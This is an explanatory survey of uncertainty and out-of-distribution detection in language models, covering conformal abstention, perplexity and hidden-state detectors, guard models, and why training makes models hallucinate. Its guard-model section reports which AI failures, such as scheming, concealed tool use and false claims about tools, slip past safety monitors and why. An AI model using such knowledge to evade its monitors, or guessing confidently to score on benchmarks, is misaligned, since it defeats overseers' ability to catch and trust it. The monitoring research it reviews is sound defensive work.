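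Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common formula for its effective size is (Σ w)² / Σ w², where w is the weight of each example. If the set has 90 daytime photographs and 10 night-time ones, and the weights make the two groups count equally, the effective size is 36 instead of 100.

The method also requires that the new distribution produce no inputs that had zero probability under the old one, because such inputs have no calibration scores and their density ratio is not finite. These are exactly the inputs that a strict definition counts as OOD. For example, if all the calibration photographs were taken in daytime, reweighting them cannot show how the network performs at night.

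An input can also be possible but very rare under the old distribution. The procedure gives the new input its own weight and treats its unknown score as infinite. With an error target of 10% and 99 calibration examples whose weights average 1, any input with a density ratio above 11 gets an infinite threshold, so its prediction set includes every label. This is a sensible response to an unfamiliar input, but the developer has to know the density ratio. That ratio is essentially the ideal OOD score from the section on learning theory, so the developer must have already solved much of the detection problem to use this method.

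A developer can estimate the ratio from unlabelled new inputs by training a classifier to tell them from the old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, p / (1 − p) is proportional to the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues got coverage of 91.0% this way. One of their two classifiers had the right mathematical form for the shift they had created. The other sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so they capped its outputs. Their problem had only five input dimensions, and estimating the ratio for photographs is much harder.

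### What online methods guarantee

Online conformal methods require no density ratio or overlap, because they adjust the error target after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the long-run error target, αₜ is the target at step t, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. The value of errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 if it contained it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

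For any sequence of data, the share of misses after T predictions differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.1, this bound is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee applies over the long run, so coverage can be poor for a while after a sudden shift. A larger γ speeds up the response but makes set sizes less stable.

Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks. For Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, coverage fell far below 90% with a fixed target but stayed close to 90% with the adaptive method. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods. The method in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recovered faster than earlier ones in simulations with an abrupt change.

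These methods need the correct answer after each prediction. Stock prices are soon known, but a hospital may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis. The guarantee also covers only the overall share of misses. A method could keep misses to 10% by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, so it can meet the guarantee without identifying unfamiliar inputs.

### Conformal abstention for language models

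A set of answers is impractical for an open-ended question because a correct answer can take many forms. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead use calibration questions to set a threshold for an answer's uncertainty score. If the score is above the threshold, the model replies "I don't know". One such score is perplexity, which is higher when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote.

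One guarantee covers how often the model answers. If α is now the intended share of abstentions and n is the number of calibration questions, the model answers with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The other guarantee covers conditional correctness, the probability that an answer is right given that the model did not abstain:

P(correct | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · c/n

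Here c is the number of calibration questions the model gets right, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the threshold keeps.

Suppose the model gets 50 of 99 calibration questions right, and the developer wants it to answer half of all questions. The threshold is then the 50th smallest uncertainty score. If 40 of the 50 answers with scores at or below the threshold are correct, 1 − β is 40/51 and the bound is 77.7%.

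This bound is better understood as an estimate than as a strict finite-sample guarantee, because the proof treats the observed share c/n as the model's true accuracy. In the example, that share is 50.5%, but a true accuracy of 45% would be within ordinary sampling error, and the formula would then give 69%. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), a method called COIN uses upper confidence bounds to control the error rate among accepted answers with high probability.

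Conditional correctness is still a more useful target than the joint error rate, which is the probability that the model both answers and is wrong. An earlier conformal method limited the joint error rate, but a model that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong has a joint error rate of only 10%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

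The bound is useful only if correct answers get lower uncertainty scores than wrong ones. Xu and colleagues try to improve the scores using the geometry of the model's internal vectors. Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, which they regard as the main store of factual knowledge. They measure how much this block contributes to a token's vector, how far it rotates the vector, and how closely the vector aligns with the average directions for correct and incorrect answers. Rotation matters because stretching a vector does not change which next token ranks highest. A small trained model combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

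With Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.71 and 0.86 on six datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity alone. The average conditional correctness was 75.0%, the highest of the methods compared, but this is a measured average, not a guaranteed level. All the models tested had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a proof that, even with a perfect uncertainty score, a model with an error rate of μ must abstain on at least (μ − ε)/(1 − ε) of questions to reach a lower error rate ε. For example, a model that is wrong half the time must abstain on at least a third of questions for 75% of the answers it gives to be correct.

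Both guarantees assume that the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions and that the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Xu and colleagues split each dataset at random into calibration and test questions, so their experiments satisfy exchangeability by design and do not test the guarantees under a distribution shift. They apply the term "out-of-distribution" to reference questions that the model answered wrongly, whatever their source.

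A developer can at least monitor participation, the share of questions the model answers, without labels. If the model was supposed to answer half of all questions and now answers only a third, the questions have probably changed. But if it answers unfamiliar questions with low perplexity, participation stays the same while correctness falls.

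## Can unfamiliar inputs to a language model be detected?

Detectors can usually identify a text that differs plainly from a chosen set of reference texts, such as a question about space sent to a system that rates film reviews. They are much less reliable when familiar and unfamiliar texts come from the same source and differ only in the property the developer cares about, such as whether a comment is hateful. Several of the best published results come from tests where the two groups also differ in length or source, which probably makes detection look easier than it is.

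### Unfamiliar compared with what?

It is unclear what would count as OOD for a large language model, because its training data are vast and often undisclosed. Almost any sensible sentence resembles something in them, so "outside the pretraining data" is hard to check and rarely useful as a definition.

Researchers therefore choose a reference distribution, such as the inputs for one task, the data used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower collection), or a set of harmless prompts. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) defines an input as OOD if it differs from the reference for a particular deployment, whether or not it appeared in the pretraining data. For example, a toxic message is OOD relative to a set of harmless conversations even if the model was trained on thousands like it.

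Whether a text is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the distribution it is compared with. "What is in my bank accounts?" is an ordinary request to a bank's assistant, but it is OOD for a component that only handles transfers.

An input's unfamiliarity is also weak evidence of whether the model can answer it. The question "What did my neighbour have for breakfast?" contains only common words, but no model could know the answer. A model can easily answer "wHaT iS tWo pLuS tWo?" despite the strange capitalization. The methods in this section are meant to detect unusual text, and a later section covers the separate problem of detecting false answers.

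### Perplexity and likelihood ratios

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole text, and a detector can flag texts with a low likelihood. But every extra token lowers the product, so a long text can have a lower likelihood than a short one even when the model predicted each of its tokens far better. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a likelihood of 10⁻¹⁰, while a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a likelihood of about 10⁻³⁰.

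Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the T tokens of the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

It is 10 for the short text and 2 for the long one, so the short text now counts as more surprising.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly raw likelihood can fail. In one test, the ID texts were internet newsgroup posts and the OOD texts were sentences from film reviews, which were much shorter. With Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the AUROC was 0.008, so nearly every film-review sentence received a higher likelihood than nearly every newsgroup post.

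Their remedy is to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

s(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The base model plays the same role as the background model described in the section on learning theory, so a text no longer looks familiar just because it is short. On the newsgroup test, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

Using the base model this way assumes that OOD inputs will be ordinary human language. The assumption worked well for the Enron emails, where the ratio separated spam from other messages with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.721 for raw likelihood. For spam text messages, raw likelihood did better, with an AUROC of 0.960 compared with 0.866 for the ratio. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because such messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which are not ordinary language. Length may also have helped raw likelihood, since spam and genuine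 messages in the text-message collection differ greatly in length.

The ratio works less well on near-OOD inputs. On CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, it detected requests outside the known categories with an AUROC of 0.917 and an FPR@95 of 38.4%. An older method that used the category labels reached an AUROC of 0.982.

The ratio can fail on short questions. Zhang and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned for mathematics, with maths problems as ID and general yes-or-no questions as OOD. The AUROC was 0.13, much worse than guessing. They then had the model write an answer and included it in the score, because such models often give absurd answers to unfamiliar questions. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the maths model calculated a percentage of states and answered 30. The ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.75 with this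 model, but only 0.13 when they repeated the test with a legal model. The ratio for the answer alone had an AUROC above 0.5 in every test, though sometimes as low as 0.61.

### Distance between hidden states

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token in a text. The last token's vector can depend on everything before it, so a detector can treat it as a summary of the text and measure its distance from the summaries of reference texts. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores used for image classifiers also work here.

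*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the first LLaMA models (7 to 65 billion parameters), which are now several generations old. Its far-OOD texts were whole datasets from other tasks. When the reference was film reviews, for example, they included questions such as "Who was the first American in space?" Distance scores had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size, without any fine-tuning.

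The near-OOD texts come from splitting the banking and travel requests in CLINC150 by topic, so a transfer request might be in-distribution and a question about a balance OOD. The table gives the results for the Mahalanobis score.

| Reference | Model | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 7 billion parameters | 0.896 | 56.8% |
| Banking | 65 billion parameters | 0.951 | 25.5% |
| Travel | 7 billion parameters | 0.895 | 68.0% |
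| Travel | 65 billion parameters | 0.959 | 18.2% |

Larger models were clearly better, and fine-tuning on the reference task also helped. Softmax confidence was much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.72 for banking with the smallest model and a worse-than-chance result on one of the far-OOD tests.

The near-perfect far-OOD results are less impressive than they look. Film reviews and trivia questions differ in topic, length, punctuation and sentence type, and a detector can score well by picking up on only one of these differences.

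### How much of the signal is length?

Suppose 80% of spam messages are long, compared with 10% of genuine ones. A score that is 1 for long messages and 0 for short ones would have an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half, even though it ignores the words in the messages. To remove this advantage, a researcher can group messages by length and draw equal numbers of spam and genuine messages from each group. The AUROC of the length score then falls to 0.5.

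Saghir applied this kind of matching to several detectors that use a text's trajectory, or how its hidden states change from layer to layer. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Input-D²H measures how widely the tokens' vectors spread and how far they drift across layers. Input-TV measures how much a text's distance from the reference fluctuates across layers. CED-1C compares distances between embeddings. Saghir adapted these three detectors from earlier methods, so the results do not necessarily apply to the originals. The fourth detector, the trajectory radius, is a Mahalanobis distance computed from nine features, such as how sharply the hidden states change direction between neighbouring layers.

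| Score | Jailbreaks, unmatched | Jailbreaks, matched | Spam, unmatched | Spam, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| CED-1C | 0.839 | 0.626 | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| Input-TV | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.528 | 0.805 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Without matching, Input-D²H looks like the best spam detector of the four. With matching, it is barely better than guessing, while Input-TV goes from useless to fairly good. (Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safety training.)

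Matching also changes which texts are in the test. For the trajectory radius, only 30% of the spam-test messages remained, because few spam and genuine messages have similar lengths. A developer whose spam really is longer may be happy to use length as a clue. But the detector then fails on short spam messages, and the developer can't tell this from an AUROC of 0.919.

### How a distance score can rank texts backwards

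Matching also showed that the distance score tended to rank hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones. On new examples of both, the score had an AUROC of 0.444. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same nine features had an AUROC of 0.644 on the same tweets, so the features did contain some information about which tweets were hateful.

This can happen even though the hateful tweets are centred further from the reference. Suppose a single feature has ID values of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and OOD values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The ID centre is 0 and the OOD centre is 1, but the OOD values are so tightly packed that they are all closer to 0 than four of the five ID values. Ranking by distance from 0 puts only 3 of the 15 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.2. Ranking by the value itself puts 9 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.6.

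For any group of points,

average squared distance from the reference = squared distance of the group's centre + average squared spread around that centre.

In the example, the average squared distance is 0 + 8 = 8 for the ID values and 1 + 0.17 = 1.17 for the OOD values, where the first term comes from the centre and the second from the spread. The hateful tweets followed the same pattern. Compared with ordinary tweets, their centre added 0.38 to the average squared distance, but their tighter spread reduced it by 2.08.

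Saghir tested this explanation by moving the OOD points towards or away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread. Spreading the points out raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic conversations. Spam was more spread out than genuine messages, so equalising the spread pulled its points together, and the AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.636. Spread therefore affects the ranking, but equalising it is not a remedy, because it can make detection worse, it requires labels, and the moved points may not correspond to any real text.

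Reversing the score doesn't work in general either. It would improve detection of hateful tweets only to 0.556, and it would rank spam and jailbreaks incorrectly, which the original score ranks correctly. As with density scores, a developer with only ID data can't tell whether reversing the score would help.

The reversal appeared again on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, with an AUROC of 0.467 (95% interval 0.448 to 0.487), and when ordinary tweets were the reference and ironic ones were OOD, with an AUROC of 0.435. In ten other evaluations, five AUROCs were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive, so reversal is a risk in particular tasks and not the normal outcome. One independent researcher did the study, using models with 0.36 to 4 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether much larger models behave the same way.

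### Adding detectors to a safety classifier

A weak detector can still be useful if it catches cases that another safeguard misses. Many developers run their language model alongside a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. The guard model can fail on kinds of misbehaviour that its training data did not include.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark to measure this, called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven known kinds of failure, then tested them on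 those seven. The underlying models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of such failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly after pretraining.

They added two OOD detectors to the guard model. One was the perplexity of the conversation under a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last hidden state from those of safe conversations. The combined score is

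S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x),

where λ is as large as possible without reducing the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. Choosing λ therefore required no OOD examples. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught, using guard models built from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
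|---|---|---|
| Steering the user into harmful actions | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Concealed use of software tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about software tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations. The average over the seven unfamiliar failures alone rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single model because its members' outputs were nearly identical.

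The paper claims that adding OOD detectors to a guard model helped more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This holds for the Qwen2.5 family. On the seven failures, the 1.5-billion-parameter guard model caught 21.5% alone and 29.9% with both detectors, while the 32-billion-parameter model caught 28.5% alone. The claim does not hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest guard model caught 27.4% with both detectors and the largest caught 32.9% without them. Adding the detectors to a small guard model still takes little compute, but a narrow advantage in one model family is not enough to establish a general rule.

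No method caught even 20% of the last three failures in the table. Perplexity depends on the average log loss across all tokens, so a few telling words in a long conversation can have little effect on it. Suppose 495 of 500 tokens have an average log loss of 2, and the five that contain a false claim have a log loss of 10. The perplexity is then 8.0, compared with 7.4 if every token had a log loss of 2. Flattery is easier to detect with perplexity because it runs through the whole reply.

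The Mahalanobis detector has a different limitation, because it can miss unfamiliar inputs whose hidden states resemble those of familiar ones. In one large guard model, the hidden states of familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Several kinds of unfamiliar failure fell on the same line, so they did not look unusual. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had discarded distinctions that training did not require, much as the cat-dog network gave a fox the features of a dog.

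Training on more kinds of failure helped unevenly. When a guard model trained on six of the seven kinds, leaving out scheming, its detection of scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%. When the training left out insecure code instead, the model still caught only 1.9% of it.

MOOD has better controls than most tests of this kind. Another language model checked samples of the data and found each failure in at least 92.8% of the test conversations meant to show it and in at most 7.8% of the training conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these training matches to mistakes by the checking model. For three of the seven failures (steering, flattery and scheming), the users' prompts came from the same source as the training data, so only the replies were unusual, and detection still improved. The test and training conversations overlap in length, but the researchers did not match their lengths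 as Saghir did.

### The cost in false alarms

The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to familiar safe conversations. Feng and colleagues tested unfamiliar ones by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis detector instead raised it to 98.4%.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are unsafe in one of the seven unfamiliar ways. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guard model catches about 31 of the unsafe conversations and raises 99 false alarms. The two detectors together catch about 39. But if 100 of the safe conversations are in Swahili, almost all are flagged too, and false alarms roughly double.

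Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference set reduced its false alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, without reducing its detection of unsafe conversations. A developer who notices such mistakes can therefore correct them with a few examples, but the first users to write in a new language or about a new subject would still be flagged until then.

### Learning only what is safe

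*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no harmful examples. Its detector, T3, learns what safe prompts look like and flags any prompt that differs enough from them. It uses three separate models to turn text into vectors, so it needs no access to the language model it protects.

For each new prompt, T3 measures whether it falls within the usual neighbourhood of any safe prompt, how many such neighbourhoods it falls within, whether any safe prompts fall within its own neighbourhood, and how many do. These four measurements from each of the three models give 12 numbers, and T3 flags prompts whose numbers would be unusual for a safe prompt. The reference set contained about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions.

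The table compares one version of T3 with the best other method in each test. The other methods included commercial moderation services and specialised guard models. Ganguly and colleagues use the reversed FPR@95 mentioned in the first section, which here is the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones.

| Test | T3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (OffensEval) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
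| Hate speech (Davidson) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| Safe prompts that look dangerous (OR-Bench) | 25.2% | 14.8% |

These results are strong on some tests, but less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares T3's rates of 2.0% and 3.5% with 75.2% and 61.7% for the "best baseline", but Perspective API, a commercial service in the same comparison, had the much lower rates shown here.

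The larger concern is that the safe and harmful texts came from different sources. The safe ones were instructions written for an AI assistant, and many of the harmful ones were tweets or online comments. A detector that only distinguished tweets from instructions would do very well on the first two tests, but it would also flag harmless tweets. The same concern applies to the paper's tests in more than a dozen languages, where T3's AUROC barely changed across languages. The safe reference prompts were in English, so these tests do not show how T3 would treat a harmless prompt in Korean, and the Swahili result gives some reason for concern.

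Two of T3's measurements also depend on the other prompts in the test, because those prompts determine the size of each new prompt's neighbourhood. Scores from a test on thousands of tweets may therefore not carry over to a single tweet among ordinary requests.

When Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred replies in a collection as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, no method did much better than chance. They blame the collection, whose "safe" replies contain plenty of profanity, and this is probably part of the explanation. But because both kinds of reply came from the same collection, the methods also couldn't use differences in source to tell them apart.

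T3 and Saghir's distance score were both tested on Civil Comments, so their results can be roughly compared. T3 had an AUROC of 0.968 at separating toxic comments from safe instructions. Saghir's score had an AUROC of 0.467 at separating toxic comments from harmless ones in the same collection, matched for length. The detectors use different models and features, so the source of the safe texts may not account for the whole difference. Running T3 on Saghir's matched comments would show how much of the difference remains when both detectors are tested on the same texts.

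## Why does training lead language models to guess?

Language models guess partly because pretraining teaches them to produce text full of specific facts, many of which are missing from their training data, and partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the first claim in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and argue for the second. There is much less evidence for the second, and it is unclear whether different scoring would stop the guessing.

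A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

### Writing text and judging it

The theorem concerns base models, which have learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text but have had no further training as assistants. It implies that a base model that is bad at judging whether a given text is valid must also make many errors when it writes.

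Suppose there is a finite set of plausible texts. Some are valid (the set V), the rest are errors (the set E), and the training data contain only valid ones. In the judging test, half the texts come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A model can take this test without extra training by accepting any text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

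err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that the model misjudges in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own texts pass the 1/|E| threshold and how often training texts do.

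Suppose one person's birthday is missing from the training data, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is correct and 364 are wrong. Each probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error. This misclassifies all the valid texts, which make up half the test, and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 = 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

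The proof handles the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model accepts an error, it must write that error with a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the model rejects valid texts, part of the training distribution lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put about as much of its own probability there. Each valid text below the threshold gets at most 1/|E| of that probability, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must go to errors.

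Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model's texts passed the threshold less often than training texts do, raising the probabilities of all the passing texts by the same factor would lower the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the absolute value of the slope of the loss with respect to this factor. A model that is flexible enough to make this adjustment and has reached a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ of zero. This is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gave every text the same probability would also satisfy it.

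### Birthdays that appear once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot predict one person's birthday from other people's. The model's error rate on such facts depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements whose subject appears in no other statement.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new, whose birthday the model cannot have learned. A calibrated model still gives a date for such people as often as the training text would, and the date is almost always wrong. The model should therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

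The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million statements and a δ of zero, the bound is 18.0%. With a million statements it falls to 7.7%, and with ten thousand it is below zero and therefore uninformative. The 20% figure is thus an approximation for very large training sets.

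Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to this limit. It memorises every birthday in its training data and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else, and its error rate in the example is at most about 20.1%. Its errors are all on birthdays that never appear in that data. The birthdays that appear once, which it has memorised, only help us estimate how common the missing ones are.

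The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If 80 of 100 statements are about four celebrities and the other 20 are each about a different person, the singletons account for 20% of the statements but 83% of the people. The bound also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks mostly about little-known people would see more errors.

Country capitals appear many times in training data, and language models rarely get them wrong. Publications usually appear many times too, but models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a network that represents the facts poorly. An extreme case is a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", its prediction cannot depend on whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". If both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between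 "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

### Familiar questions with missing answers

In the birthday theorem, the questions a model gets after training come from the same distribution as those in training. The errors occur without distribution shift, so even a perfect OOD detector would not prevent them.

Suppose the training data include Mia Holdner's birthday but not Colin Merivale's. Questions asking for the two birthdays differ only in the name, so a detector based on perplexity or hidden states may score both as equally typical of the training data. An unfamiliar name can suggest that the model lacks the answer, but a person can appear in thousands of documents that never give their birthday. As with the hairless cat in the first section, the question about Merivale's birthday is in-distribution and the uncertainty is epistemic.

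Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate cause of errors. Their example is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training data and which some models get wrong. The wording is unusual, but the models don't lack any fact they need to answer the question.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the model's δ is large. If the training text gives the date for 90% of birthday questions and "I don't know" for the rest, then only 10% of training replies pass the threshold, while all of the model's replies do. So δ is 0.9, and the lower bound on errors falls below zero.

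A model can avoid errors and still be useful. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. This applies to those that fit their training data well and are calibrated, in the sense that δ is small. Later training can move a model away from both conditions.

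Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough to stop a model from guessing. People write it when they don't know the answer themselves, which has little to do with what the model has seen. If 10% of the birthday questions in the text are answered with "I don't know", a calibrated base model learns to give that answer 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, it still guesses whenever it has not seen the birthday.

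Other impossibility results also depend on what the model has to do. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) describes a proof that no computable model can reproduce every computable function that might define the correct answers. Some failures are therefore unavoidable if the range of questions is unlimited. The proof does not establish how common these failures are, and a failure is a hallucination only if the model answers instead of abstaining.

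Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied the range of text a model can produce. As Kalai and colleagues summarise this work, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either write some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A model that abstains produces the narrower range.

A model can also get answers wrong because finding them takes too much computation. Suppose a base model has to decrypt messages without the key and cannot break the cipher. Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that if the model is calibrated and its training text always gives the correct decryption, it will almost always be wrong. The encrypted message may completely determine the answer, but the model has no feasible way to work it out, though it could still reply "I don't know".

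OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer a model could find.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. So guessing never scores lower than abstaining, and on average it scores higher whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

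Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has other models rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help, and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on the factual questions of SimpleQA. o4-mini was more accurate, answering 20.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini also answered 76.8% incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more often. If one point were deducted for each error, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

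Benchmark scores can shape behaviour because developers use them when choosing data, training methods and which model to release. At most, the scores exert pressure that developers can resist, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route through training on human preferences. Annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the reward model trained on their choices scores such answers higher.

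### A penalty for errors

Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in the main benchmarks for language models, and stating the rule in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is the chosen confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

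p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At a confidence of 0.6, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 0.9, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, answering would have the higher expected score in both cases.

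An equivalent rule gives t points for abstaining and none for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

The question has to state the confidence threshold because the right threshold depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. If the threshold is hidden, no imperfect model can be best for every possible penalty. If it is stated, one model can guess freely at a threshold of 0 and abstain more often at 0.9. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cautions that a stated threshold provides only an incentive and does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of being right.

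### Do models follow the stated rule?

Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores with ordinary grading, where the prompt did not mention scoring, and with a stated penalty of 1 point per error.

| Model | Ordinary grading | With safeguard | Stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
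|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

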